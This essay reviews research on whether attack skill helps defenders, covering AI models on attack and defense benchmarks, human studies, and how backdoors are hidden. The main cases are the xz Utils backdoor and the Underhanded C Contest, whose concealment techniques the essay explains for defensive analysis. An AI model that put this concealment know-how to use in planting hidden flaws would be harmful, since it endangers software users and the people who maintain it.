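In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), Kassianik, Nelson and Singer ran the same models on attack and defense tasks. The attack tasks were the 39 puzzles in Cybench, in which an agent must break into or decode something to obtain a secret string. The defense tasks were 31 questions, taken from a 2017 competition, about two intrusions at a fictional company. Agents answered them by searching the company's logs. Each attempt could cost up to $2.10.

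| Model | Attack tasks solved | Defense points earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 41.6% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6% | 38.4% |

The weakest models here were poor at both attack and defense, so some general ability probably helps with both. Among the stronger models, the best attacker was not the best defender. DeepSeek v4 Flash beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 10 percentage points on attack and trailed it by 21 on defense. Refusals account for little of the attack gap, since Opus 4.8 refused only five of 117 attack attempts.

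The defense scores are less trustworthy than they look because the competition's questions and data have been public for years. Given the questions but not the logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. Claude Fable 5 is a better example of real investigation because it earned 14.6% without the logs and 88.4% with them. It isn't in the table because it refused every attack task.

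In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when they gave 23 models a copy of a hacked computer's disk and the alerts from its security software. GPT-5.5, the best attacker in the table, ranked ninth at finding what the intruder had left behind. The exact ranking deserves some caution because one of the three AI models that graded the reports was Claude Opus 4.7, which came first, and several of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models that came third and fifth.

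These results are good evidence that attack ability doesn't guarantee an equal ability to spot intrusions. They don't show that a model can defend well without any attack ability, because the best defenders were also capable attackers.

### Guided questions and open search

Scores depend heavily on how much information a model starts with. The most guided tests give the model the evidence and a specific question about it. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models on malware analysis and reports about attackers. Cyber Security News gives accuracies of about 15% to 28% on its 609 malware questions and 43% to 53% on its 588 questions about threat reports. Those scores are low but well above random guessing, which would get about 0.63% on the malware questions and 1.7% on the threat report questions, according to SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*.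 The scores come from 2025 models, so they don't measure what current models can do.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025) requires agents to find the evidence themselves by querying 57 tables of logs from attacks on a Microsoft cloud system. Its 7,542 questions were generated from maps of how the evidence in each attack connects. Because each task is still a specific question about an attack, the agent already knows that one occurred. The benchmark also gives credit for useful intermediate steps, and Microsoft (2025) reported that newer models were making significant progress on it.

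*Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) introduces CYBERTEAM, a benchmark that divides an investigation into 30 linked tasks, from identifying the attacker to suggesting repairs. It gives models nine operations to use, such as extracting names and addresses from a report or summarizing a long log. Models did better with this structure than when they reasoned in their own way, especially on tasks that depended on earlier answers. The structure reflects how defenders investigate, and it doesn't make a model better at attacking. However, much of the work in CYBERTEAM is interpreting text about threats, so the results may not show how much the same structure would help an agent search a large database.

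Models can still raise false alarms when they are shown where to look. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five older models on the relevant stretches of system logs, so the models didn't have to search. In one set of scenarios, all five models recognized all five attacks, but GPT-5 also flagged 8% of the innocent log segments, and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 80%. When attacks are rare, even the lower rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. GPT-5 mini did exactly as well as GPT-5 on this task, so a larger model wasn't necessarily better.

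An alert gives an agent less help than a specific question, but it still provides a starting point. In *LEGION*, Amouyal, Glick and colleagues (2026) simulated a healthcare company with about 600,000 logged events and another company with more than two million. An agent received a short alert, typically naming one person or device, and had to work out the rest of the attack. Agents using GPT-5.5 found 89% to 97% of the attack events, depending on the company and how the researchers organized the agents' work.

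That is not directly comparable with 3.8%, because the studies scored their agents differently, so the alert and the newer model don't explain the whole difference. Amouyal and colleagues counted an event as found if it appeared in the agent's search results, while Chona and colleagues counted it only if the agent submitted its exact time. The agents in *LEGION* were less accurate when they had to submit answers. Only 61% to 72% of the addresses and domains they reported as signs of the attack were correct.

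*APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) came closer to open search and tested a more recent model. Agents started with three unverified leads, one from the attack and two from innocent activity. Less than 0.07% of the records in the full collection belonged to attacks. An attack action counted as found if the agent's searches returned enough records to establish it. With complete logs, GPT-6 Astra found 80.3% of the actions that the logs could establish. Looking up only the three leads would have found 16.4%.

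In April 2026, MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* quoted Kumar's prediction that language models would keep improving at attack "but not at defense". The two benchmarks are too different for a comparison of their results to measure progress, but GPT-6 Astra's result makes the prediction look doubtful. It also means the 3.8% is a poor guide to what models can do now.

### Why the searches fail

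Lack of knowledge about attacks probably isn't the main reason models miss intrusions. Black Hat MEA notes that models can describe common attack tools and techniques well, and Anand and colleagues found that when models correctly identified an attack, their explanations were usually accurate. An exception was a group of scenarios in which models had to find connections that could let an intruder control other computers. The best model found only seven of 19, even though it had the right log lines.

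Many of the hardest cases in *LEGION* involved very little hacking. In one, an employee who was about to resign used a valid password to download many files, and the agents found only 50% to 66% of the events. In another, an attacker spread fake invoice emails over several weeks. Knowing how to write an exploit wouldn't help much with either. To recognize the theft, an agent has to compare the downloads with what that employee normally does.

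The amount of data also seems to matter less than one might expect. When Amouyal and colleagues tripled the number of events per employee, the share of attack events that one type of agent found fell from 91% to 89%, and the share of its reported signs that were real fell from 69% to 65%. Tripling the number of harmless events designed to look suspicious had even less effect. But these agents had an alert, which let them focus on one person or device. A larger database might be a much bigger problem for agents without an alert.

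There is better evidence that models search badly. In Kassianik and colleagues' comparison, Opus 4.8 used about six tool calls per attempt on the defense questions, while DeepSeek v4 Flash used about 48 and scored much lower. Doubling DeepSeek's budget raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money often goes to searches made after an agent has missed the important clue.

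In one example from *APTInvestBench*, an agent with complete logs found the records showing which program had created a malicious file. When the researchers removed the network logs, the agent asked for a web log that no longer existed and never retrieved those records, although they were still available.

Agents also tend to investigate the clues they are given and look for little else. In *SecRespond*, only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions could trigger an alert, and the rest left traces on the disk without triggering one. The models usually found what the alerts pointed to but rarely searched the whole disk. On average, they scored 75.4% at detecting things like malicious files and processes, but 58.8% at detecting the mechanisms that let an attacker stay in the system after a restart or cleanup. A conventional scanner did far worse, scoring 43.6% and 2.1% on the same tasks.

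Defenders also have no reliable sign that their search is finished, whereas attackers know when they have got in. Simbian's tests allowed agents up to 50 queries per search, but Jacobs reports that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they treated the search as complete.

If this is a major cause, extra attempts should help attackers more than defenders, because attackers can tell which attempt succeeded. The results are mixed. When DeepSeek v4 Flash could spend more than $0.80 per task, its success rate rose 10 percentage points on attack tasks but did not improve on defense tasks. GPT-5.5 gained about three points on attack and seven on defense, though it had already solved nearly all the attack tasks it could.

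Agents also leave some of the evidence they find out of their reports. Across 11 models and seven kinds of log coverage in *APTInvestBench*, agents retrieved enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could establish, but cited enough for only 25.0% in their reports. To close this gap, agents need to get better at writing reports, and learning to attack is unlikely to help with that.

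## Whether people with attacking experience detect attacks better

It is hard to tell whether attacking experience helps by comparing defenders who have spent years breaking into systems with those who have never tried, because people who attack systems for a living differ from other defenders in many other ways. The best experiment, on about 40 students in Germany, found a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other studies suggest that seeing many attacks and knowing the system well help, and people can do both without learning to attack.

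### Judging network events

In *Effects of Cyber Security Knowledge on Attack Detection*, Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) gave people with and without security knowledge a simplified intrusion detection system. The participants looked at a series of network events, marked the ones they thought were malicious, and decided whether the series as a whole was an attack. The experts recognized more of the malicious events and wrongly marked fewer harmless ones, but their knowledge helped much less in deciding whether an attack was taking place. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that this decision also takes knowledge of the particular network.

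The experiment compared people by their knowledge of security, not their ability to break into systems. *Training for the unknown*, a related paper by the same two researchers, is more useful here because its participants learned during the experiment. They practiced classifying events and received feedback, either in detail or as a numerical summary of their performance. Those who got detailed feedback learned faster and became more accurate. They were trained to classify attacks, not to carry them out, so this is evidence against the claim that learning to recognize attacks requires learning to carry them out. However, the task was much simpler than a real investigation.

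The results were different for a new kind of attack. Participants who had received only summaries did better on it, even though they had failed to learn what some of the network data meant. The researchers attribute this to people searching less thoroughly when a situation looks familiar. The PDF classifiers trained against a single attack had a similar weakness. An experienced attacker who always breaks in the same way might have it too, but the experiment did not test its participants for that.

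The University of Waterloo's *You're better at spotting malware than you think* describes a more realistic test. Three dozen people worked in a simulated office, where messages from fake coworkers prompted them to download software, some of it malicious. The participants ranged from novices to experts in general technical skill, which is again a poor measure of attacking experience.

### Reviewing code

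For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired 30 developers to review a small web application with known vulnerabilities. Votipka, summarizing the experiment in a 2020 dissertation on how people find vulnerabilities, writes that no reviewer found all the confirmed flaws and that more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily more accurate. This result is better evidence about experience in general than about attacking experience, because a developer can build websites for ten years without attacking one.

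Votipka also cites a study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Code that more developers had reviewed was more likely to contain a vulnerability, unless one of the reviewers had taken part in an earlier review that fixed one. The overall pattern may only mean that risky code attracts more reviewers. The exception suggests that helping to fix one flaw helps a reviewer notice the next, and fixing a flaw doesn't require a working attack. However, those reviewers may simply have been better developers.

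Reviewers may also miss flaws because they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed developers, 105 of whom worked on security-sensitive software. When the researchers asked what they focused on in code review, only nine mentioned security. After the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. Developers who miss a flaw can often find it once somebody warns them it's there, though many still can't. Part of the advantage of attacking experience could therefore be the habit of looking for trouble. Encouraging that habit costs a manager less than teaching everyone to hack.

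In interviews for *Discovering Decision-Making Patterns for Security Novices and Experts*, participants looked for vulnerabilities in source code and in diagrams of networks and data flows. The evidence suggested that experts rely on their background knowledge instead of the lists of security requirements available to them. Their skill is therefore unlikely to consist only of rules anyone could look up, but we can't tell from this whether they acquired it by attacking systems, repairing them or reading about them.

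Attacking a program is not necessarily the best way to find its flaws, either. Votipka cites an experiment in which people found more vulnerabilities, and found them faster, with static analysis (examining code without running it) than with penetration testing from outside the program.

### Hackers and testers

*Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), later a chapter of Votipka's dissertation, looks more directly at people who attack software. Votipka and colleagues interviewed 15 hackers and 10 testers. Most of the hackers, who were not criminals, had done security work such as penetration testing or bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The testers checked their own companies' software for faults of all kinds.

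The testers and hackers described nearly the same process. They learn what a program does, work out which parts of it an outsider can influence, and try different inputs until something goes wrong. All ten testers and 13 of the hackers said earlier experience of finding vulnerabilities made them better at it. The hackers had more of this experience, and it was more varied. Thirteen hackers had taken part in hacking exercises, compared with four testers, whose exercises were narrower and organized by their employers. The testers also tended to work on one program or a few, while the hackers moved between many.

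Much of the experience the testers and hackers described was exposure to vulnerabilities. Nine testers and 11 hackers kept a list, on paper or in their heads, of vulnerabilities they had seen, and checked new software against it. After coming across a flaw in how a program handled LinkedIn logins, one tester knew to check Facebook and Twitter logins too.

One of the hackers spent a whole summer looking for a vulnerability in a complex program and failed. After reading reports of bugs in similar programs, the hacker went back and found one in about a month. This person could presumably write attacks both before and after reading the reports, so the new exposure seems to have made the difference. (The extra month of searching may have helped too.)

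Other experience involved actual attacks. A hacking exercise shows players new vulnerabilities and gives them practice in exploiting them, and the interviews can't separate the effects of the two. Votipka later observed 16 reverse engineers, who work out how a program functions by taking it apart. Experience helped them decide where to look and recognize possible vulnerabilities, but it too combined learning about vulnerabilities with practice in exploiting them.

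The interviews don't establish that hackers find more flaws than testers. The hackers rated their own skill at 3.5 out of 5 on average and the testers rated theirs at 2.5, yet three testers and only two hackers reported finding more than 500 vulnerabilities. Votipka notes that the count depends partly on the type of software, since flaws in web applications are numerous and often less complex. People interested in security may also have been more likely to volunteer for the interviews.

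### People who chose to attack

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company stages a series of intrusions, and its former penetration testers catch 80% of them while its other analysts catch 65%. Managers should check whether the two groups differ in other ways that could explain the gap before they use it as a reason to teach everyone to attack, as many probably would.

One problem is self-selection, and asking more people doesn't solve it. People who enjoy taking systems apart and are good at it are more likely to become attackers, and they might have been better at detection anyway. In a study of eight hardware reverse engineers that Votipka cites, those with higher working memory capacity worked more efficiently. An ability like that could help with both attack and defense.

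Attackers may also know more about how systems work. That knowledge can be enough to expose an attack, as when a database developer investigating slow logins discovered the xz Utils backdoor in 2024. In Votipka's interviews, hackers and testers reported similar knowledge of the underlying systems, though the interviewers didn't test it, so such knowledge may not explain every difference between attackers and defenders.

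Finally, attackers have usually seen more attacks. A fair comparison would match the penetration testers with analysts who know the company's systems equally well and have read about as many intrusions. If those analysts caught 78%, attacking experience would seem to account for about two of the 15 points. Even then, the two groups might differ in talent or interest, which are harder to match, so the standard solution is to decide at random who learns to attack.

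### Two courses, assigned at random

Mink and Freiling (2006) raised the question for teaching in *Is Attack Better Than Defense?*, before any experiment had answered it. In 2007, Mink ran an experiment at RWTH Aachen, a German university, and reported it in a dissertation, *Vergleich von Lehransätzen für die Ausbildung in IT-Sicherheit* (2009). Mink divided about 40 students by how much they already knew about security, then randomly assigned them to one of two three-day courses.

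The two courses had the same lectures but some different exercises. In the attack course, students removed the traces of an intrusion, exploited flaws in programs and forged network addresses. In the defense course, they searched for traces, read code and corrected its flaws, and set up secure connections.

At the end, every student received a computer with 12 security problems. These included weak passwords, an extra account with full administrator rights, a program recording network traffic, and a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's presence. Another was a harmless file that made a scanning tool report a second rootkit, which Mink included to see whether students trusted the tool blindly. Three configuration tasks brought the maximum score to 15 points.

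| Knowledge before the course | Attack course | Defense course |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 5.41 | 5.45 |
| A lot | 6.82 | 5.96 |
| All students | 6.11 | 5.70 |

The attack group scored 0.41 points higher overall. If the courses were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 53% of the time (p = 0.529). The apparent advantage for students who already knew a lot could also easily be due to chance.

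This doesn't show that the courses were equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from Mink's p-value, runs from about 0.9 points in favor of the defense course to 1.7 points in favor of the attack course. An advantage of 1.7 points would be about 30% of the defense group's score, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit from the attack course. It didn't even find a statistically significant sign that students who knew more about security beforehand did better on the final test, as one would expect (p = 0.145).

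The attack group gained more on a written test of security knowledge. Its average rose from about 19.6 to 28.2 points out of 41, while the defense group's rose from about 19.9 to 25.5. Mink didn't check whether this difference was statistically significant. At least one question was about which program an attacker could use to overwhelm a server, and questions like that would favor the attack group.

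The two groups also approached the final test differently. Students from the defense course looked earlier for weak passwords and unnecessary network services, while those from the attack course looked earlier for rootkits and more often noticed that something was recording network traffic. Mink was struck that the defense group left rootkits until late, although searching for them had been one of its exercises. These differences suggest that the attack students were quicker to suspect an intruder, which is some of the best evidence that learning to attack helps with detection, though it comes from only one small experiment.

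Several problems with the experiment would have favored the attack group. The defense course ran first, and computer crashes and full disks delayed its lectures and shortened its exercises. By the time the attack course ran a week later, the instructors had fixed most of these problems and had practiced their lectures. They also knew what Mink hoped to find.

The overlap between the two courses would also have hidden a benefit of learning to attack. Students in both courses cracked passwords, exploited a memory flaw and installed a rootkit, because Mink found it hard to separate attack from defense in the exercises. The experiment therefore compared students who had practiced attacking a lot with students who had practiced it less, and it doesn't show how well someone with no attack ability would have done. Attack and defense may be hard to separate outside the classroom too, since administrators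 routinely check their own systems with some of the same tools attackers use.

Mink ran a revised version in 2008 at Mannheim and Aachen that separated the courses more clearly. Mink and Greifeneder (2010) report "a tendency in favor of the offensive approach" in *Evaluation of the Offensive Approach in Information Security Education*. This gives some support to teaching defenders to attack, but it is not strong evidence.

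### Good attackers with weak defenses

Learning to attack does not automatically make people good at writing secure code, which is one form of defense. Some good attackers in a New York University class were not good at it. Hooshangi, Weiss and Cappos, in *Can the Security Mindset Make Students Better Testers?* (2015), studied an assignment given to 75 students. Each student first wrote a program to control who could read a file, overwrite it or add to it. The students then received everyone's programs and wrote attacks to get past them. The researchers ran 325 valid attacks against each of 61 working programs, for a total of 19,825 trials.

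The best attacker defeated 92% of the programs and the worst 23%. Students who wrote good defenses also tended to write good attacks, but the reverse was not reliably true. Hooshangi and colleagues suggest that students may benefit more from an emphasis on defense, though they acknowledge that they haven't established causation.

The asymmetry makes some sense, since an attack needs to exploit only one mistake and some mistakes were common. For instance, many programs worked only if no more than one file was open, so a single attack that opened several files defeated many of them.

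The result shows that attack skill doesn't carry over to every part of defense. It doesn't show that people can attack well without recognizing anything, because the attackers had to recognize flaws in other students' programs. Every student also wrote their defense before attacking, so we can't learn from this class whether practicing attacks would have improved it.

### Fluency without practice

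The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk about a field as its practitioners do, and to make sound judgments about it, without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking with practitioners over a long period. Collins and Evans call the ability to do the work itself "contributory expertise."

They tested the idea with imitation games. A judge from some group sends written questions to two hidden people, one from the same group and one pretending to be. If the judge can't tell them apart, the pretender has mastered the group's language. Color-blind people did well when they pretended to see colors normally, presumably because they had spent their lives among people who talk about color. People with normal color vision did worse when they pretended to be color-blind.

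Collins also took the test himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades but did no physics of his own. He and a physicist answered the same questions about the field, and nine other physicists compared their answers. Seven couldn't tell who was who, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

This suggests that an analyst could learn to explain attacks, and to judge other people's explanations, through long contact with people who carry them out. In Votipka's interviews, all ten testers and 13 of the hackers said they had learned from more experienced people around them. Most of the hackers had also practiced, so their expertise wasn't only interactional, but much of what they learned came through conversation.

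The idea is less useful for detection, because the imitation games are no evidence that people who talk well about attacks will notice one. They are good evidence that people can explain something they can't do, but a color-blind person who passes the game still can't pick out the red apple by its color. Similarly, an analyst might discuss path traversal fluently and still overlook the missing check in the profile program.

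### Predicting the shot

The strongest evidence that doing something helps people recognize it comes from sport. *Action Anticipation and Motor Resonance in Elite Basketball Players* (Aglioti and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which ten professional players, ten coaches and sports journalists, and ten people with no basketball experience watched films of free throws. The films stopped at different points, and the viewers predicted whether the ball would go in. The players predicted the result earlier and more accurately than the other two groups. They were more accurate even before the ball left the shooter's hand, which suggests that they were reading the shooter's body movements.

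This study is especially useful because it compared players with coaches and journalists who had watched about as much basketball, so exposure alone doesn't explain the players' advantage. No study of security experts has such a good comparison group. Self-selection is still a problem, because people who are unusually good at reading movement may be more likely to become professional players.

The researchers also measured activity in the viewers' hand muscles while they watched. The coaches' and journalists' muscles responded to basketball shots too, but only the players' muscles responded differently to shots that were about to miss. This suggests that players use their own control of the movement to judge someone else's. We can't assume that the same mechanism works for cyberattacks, because an analyst reading logs sees a record of commands, not a body in motion, and usually has minutes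 or hours to think instead of a fraction of a second.

Attacking experience may still help people detect an attack in progress. Someone who has moved through a company's network as an intruder might guess the next commands from two or three early ones and look in the right place before the damage is done. Mink's final test couldn't measure this because the students examined a computer after the intruder had finished.

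## Malicious code written to look innocent

An attacker who adds a backdoor, a hidden way into a program, can write it specifically to get past reviewers, whereas an ordinary vulnerability is a mistake that nobody has tried to hide. In the best-known case, the person who caught the backdoor wasn't a security specialist, and he noticed its side effects before he knew there was an attack, even though this is the kind of recognition you would most expect to require the ability to attack.

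### The xz Utils backdoor

xz Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, which many Linux systems include. For years its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept, was Lasse Collin, who worked on it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, reconstructs what happened next.

In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small improvements. Cox finds nothing wrong with the early ones, even in retrospect. In 2022, several other people complained that Collin was too slow and should hand the project to someone else. Many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, so the attacker had probably invented these people to put pressure on Collin. By the end of 2022 Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release.

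Tan added the backdoor in two parts in February 2024. Tan first added the harmful code to the project, disguised as test files. Developers test compression programs on odd and damaged files. According to a notice that predated Tan's involvement, people had made many of the project's test files by hand, so there was no readable source to check. The next day, Tan published a release with an altered build script, which helps turn source code into a working program. The script extracted the harmful code from the test files and put it into xz's library. The script was in the downloadable release but not in the public repository, where people normally read the code. Releases often contain scripts that the repository lacks, so its presence wasn't suspicious in itself.

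The real target was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to computers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but some versions of Linux modify it so that it also loads xz's library. On those systems, the attacker could have run any command without logging in.

Andres Freund discovered the backdoor about a month later and described how in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). Over several weeks, he had noticed that logins were using a lot of processor time and that Valgrind, a tool that looks for memory errors in running programs, was reporting problems. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the new version of xz and 0.3 seconds without it. He first thought that somebody had tampered with the copy in Debian, a version of Linux, but then found the malicious script in the original release. To study the backdoor, he recorded the program's execution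 with it active and inactive, and looked for the point where the two runs diverged.

### What Freund needed to know

Freund wrote that he was "not a security researcher, nor a reverse engineer". When he published his warning, he still hadn't worked out what the backdoor checked before letting an attacker in. He had correctly recognized the code as malicious even though he could not yet fully explain the attack or use the backdoor himself.

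Freund relied on knowing how long a login should take and how to trace a slow program to its cause. Attackers use the same debugging skills, so he may well be capable of attacking some systems. The case only shows that he didn't need a working attack to find this malicious code.

Noticing a symptom wasn't enough, however. Developers of Red Hat's versions of Linux had seen the Valgrind errors by March 4, more than three weeks before Freund's warning. Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, then replaced the test files to remove the real cause. An anomaly detector might have flagged the slow logins too, but someone would still have had to reject the innocent explanations and keep looking.

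Luck also played a part, and The Intercept (2024) describes the discovery as inadvertent. Logins were slow because the backdoor searched tables of function names in memory, and Freund might not have noticed a more efficient version. Nobody knows how many similar backdoors have gone unnoticed, so one success is weak evidence that defenders can rely on this kind of discovery.

Some defenses against the same trick don't require anyone to recognize it. After the discovery, Arch Linux began building xz from the public repository instead of the downloadable release. The altered script was never in the repository, so a build from the repository would have left the harmful code in the test files unused.

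### The Underhanded C Contest

The xz attacker hid most of the backdoor where reviewers wouldn't read it, but programmers can also hide malicious behavior in code that reviewers do read. A professor at Binghamton University has run the Underhanded C Contest since 2005 to explore how people can do this, according to the contest's *FAQ*. Contestants write short, clear C programs that look trustworthy but secretly misbehave.

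*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) describes a challenge based on nuclear disarmament. One country wants proof that another is destroying real warheads, but neither wants to reveal its weapon designs. They agree on a program that compares a radiation scan of each warhead with a reference scan and outputs only "yes" or "no". The contestants had to write a comparison that normally works but that the country being inspected can trick into accepting a fake.

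Linus Åkesson's winning entry is just over 60 lines long. It appears to check that the scan contains enough radiation overall, smooth out the noise, and use a standard formula to measure how closely the two scans match.

The flaw comes from the name "float_t", which two files use for the type of number in the scans. One file defines it as an eight-byte number. The other uses the definition in C's standard mathematics library, where it is normally four bytes. The first file passes on a scan of n values as 8n bytes, but the second reads only n four-byte numbers, so it ignores the second half of the scan.

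It also misreads the first half, treating each eight-byte value as two four-byte numbers. One is zero and doesn't affect the comparison, and the other is a compressed version of the original value. A count of 10 becomes about 2.6 and a count of 1,000 becomes about 4.5, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to less than twofold.

A cheating country could therefore remove all but a little of the plutonium and add another material whose radiation shows up in the second half of the scan. The total radiation would still pass its check, which uses the correct definition. The comparison omits the second half, and the missing plutonium barely changes its result for the first, so the program would output "yes".

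A reader is likely to miss this because each file looks correct on its own. To catch it, a reviewer has to know that the standard library also defines "float_t" and notice that the two files use different definitions. Somebody who noticed the mismatch could reject the program without knowing how to fake a warhead. On the web page for the entry, *Faking Fissile Material* (2016), Åkesson invites readers to find the flaw and says they are less likely to work out how to exploit it.

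About a third of the more than 40 entries used a different trick. Some calculations, such as zero divided by zero, produce a special value called "not a number", which never counts as below a threshold. A program that rejects a warhead only if its score is below the threshold will therefore accept one whose score is "not a number". Craver thinks every programmer should know about this, and says that a division with no check for zero tends to attract reviewers' attention. Reviewers can learn to look for the trick just by reading about it.

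Practice in writing such code might still make reviewers better at catching it. The contest doesn't show whether it does, because Craver reports which entries the judges liked but not how many flaws they found unaided. In one graduate security course, pairs of students hid malicious changes in a voting program of about 2,000 lines, then had a week to audit the versions from two other pairs. Two pairs examined each version. Both found about two thirds of the changes, and only one change was missed by everyone. Some students spotted a change but didn't work out what it would do.

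Those are good results, but the students already knew the original program, and all of them had written malicious changes first. Nobody seems to have isolated the effect of writing such code by randomly assigning reviewers either to write it or to study the same number of examples written by others.

### Malicious packages in public registries

Much malicious code is less subtle than this, and attackers rely on people installing it without reading it. Programmers routinely download packages of ready-made software from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. In March 2026, attackers altered litellm, a package with millions of downloads a day, by adding code that stole passwords and access keys.

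*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in combination with different prompts and settings. The models missed more than half of the malicious packages in only 1.6% of the combinations, but in 51% of them, most of the packages they flagged were harmless. Giving the models examples in the prompt lowered the average F1 from 0.74 to 0.23, which is close to the score for calling every package malicious.

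GPT-4.1 did best, with an average F1 of 0.99 and perfect scores in most settings, but the test used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files. Even with no false alarms on 93 files, the actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI has about 73 harmless packages for every malicious one, so with a 3% false positive rate, about 70% of the alarms would be false. The models tested were well behind the best available in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

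Results from actual use are more informative about false alarms. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector set to flag 0.1% of harmless packages. Over 37 days it checked 91,949 packages from PyPI, averaging 2.48 malicious packages found and about two false alarms a day. More than half of its alarms were real, and one person could easily check them all. Its recall is unknown because nobody checked the tens of thousands of packages it didn't flag.

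Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to identify which of 47 warning signs each malicious package contained. The models missed 29% of the cases where a package ran system commands, which are visible in the code. They did worse when the evidence was outside the code, missing 75% of the packages whose names imitated a popular package and 60% of the cases with a suspicious author. To recognize these, a model needs to know which packages are popular or what else the author has published, and practice in writing malware wouldn't supply that information.

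*Lexo* (2025) gives an example of the same problem. It asked GPT-5 mini to rewrite a small package without the malicious code. The model kept an instruction that downloaded more code from a web address, because many legitimate programs do that and nothing in the package showed that the downloaded code was harmful.

### Backdoors in compiled programs

Users often receive only a compiled program, which consists of processor instructions and usually lacks the names and comments that help people read source code. For *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) added backdoors to open-source network programs, compiled them, and asked AI agents to find the changes. The agents could use reverse engineering tools such as Ghidra. In most tasks, they had to identify the exact function that contained the backdoor.

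Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors, Gemini 3 Pro 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 37%. Grabowski and colleagues had made little effort to disguise them. They believe a skilled person would find them fairly easily, though they didn't test any people. On programs without a backdoor, the models reported a problem 28% of the time. The researchers think a practical detector needs a false positive rate below 0.001%, the same target Axelsson chose for intrusion detection.

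The benchmark's results page, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, includes models with fewer false alarms. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest effort setting, found 46% of the backdoors with no false positives, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% with a 17% false positive rate. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so zero false positives doesn't show that the rate is anywhere near 0.001%. These models date from early 2026 or before, but *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, published in August 2026, reports that agents still struggle to analyze compiled programs, even though they are good at security work when they have the source code.

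One of Opus 4.6's failures had little to do with a lack of attack ability. The researchers had altered dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command in a certain kind of network message. Opus 4.6 found the function that ran the command but concluded that it was probably a normal feature, because dnsmasq does run scripts for legitimate reasons. It didn't check where the command came from. Tracing the command to its source, like tracing a visitor's input in the profile program, doesn't require writing an exploit.

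Knowing what dnsmasq is supposed to do misled the model here, because the backdoor resembled a real feature. Gemini 3 Pro made the opposite mistake. It claimed that an ordinary numerical setting in one of the programs was a disguised backdoor that could run commands, although the source code only treats the setting as a number.

### Intent and effect

Suppose the programmer who wrote the profile page left out the check on purpose because somebody paid for a way in. The code would be the same as if the programmer had forgotten the check. A reviewer who notices the missing check can fix it either way, but can't tell from the code whether the programmer was malicious.

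The Underhanded C Contest gives an entry more points if its author could plausibly pass off the flaw as an honest mistake. In one entry from 2015, a missing letter "i" turned a test for infinite values into a calculation of a sine. Tan made a similar change to xz, adding a typo to a program that checked whether a Linux security feature called Landlock was available. The typo stopped the program from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock as missing. Most people would have called the same change a mistake if a trusted developer had made it.

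Code intended to be harmful can also turn out to be harmless. Researchers at the University of Minnesota tested the reviewers of Linux's core code by sending them deliberately faulty changes under false names. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* reports that one of the four changes was valid because the researchers had made a mistake while trying to insert a bug. A reviewer could have correctly accepted that change without realizing that it was meant to contain a bug.

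The university apologized for the project in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). By then, the experiment had made it harder to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones. When another researcher at the university sent a faulty change in April 2021, a leading Linux developer accused the group of again submitting bad code on purpose. Linux's developers later accepted that the university had sent most of its changes in good faith.

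Only a flaw's effect matters for repairing it, and the xz backdoor received a CVE number just as an accidental flaw would have. Intent matters when defenders decide what else to distrust. They can fix an accidental flaw and carry on, but a deliberate one makes everything else by the same author suspect. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* describes how an advisory board reviewed every earlier Linux change that it knew of from the researchers behind the experiment. Debian replaced the backdoored version of xz with version 5.4.5, but Tan was already publishing the releases when 5.4.5 came out, so that version needed scrutiny too.

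Sometimes the code is good evidence of intent. The xz backdoor checked for debugging tools and was designed not to run when it detected them, which is hard to explain as an accident. When the code is ambiguous, the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Freund considered whether someone had broken into Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Tan had been active for weeks and had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. He based that judgment on Tan's behavior, and being able to write a backdoor wouldn't have helped much.

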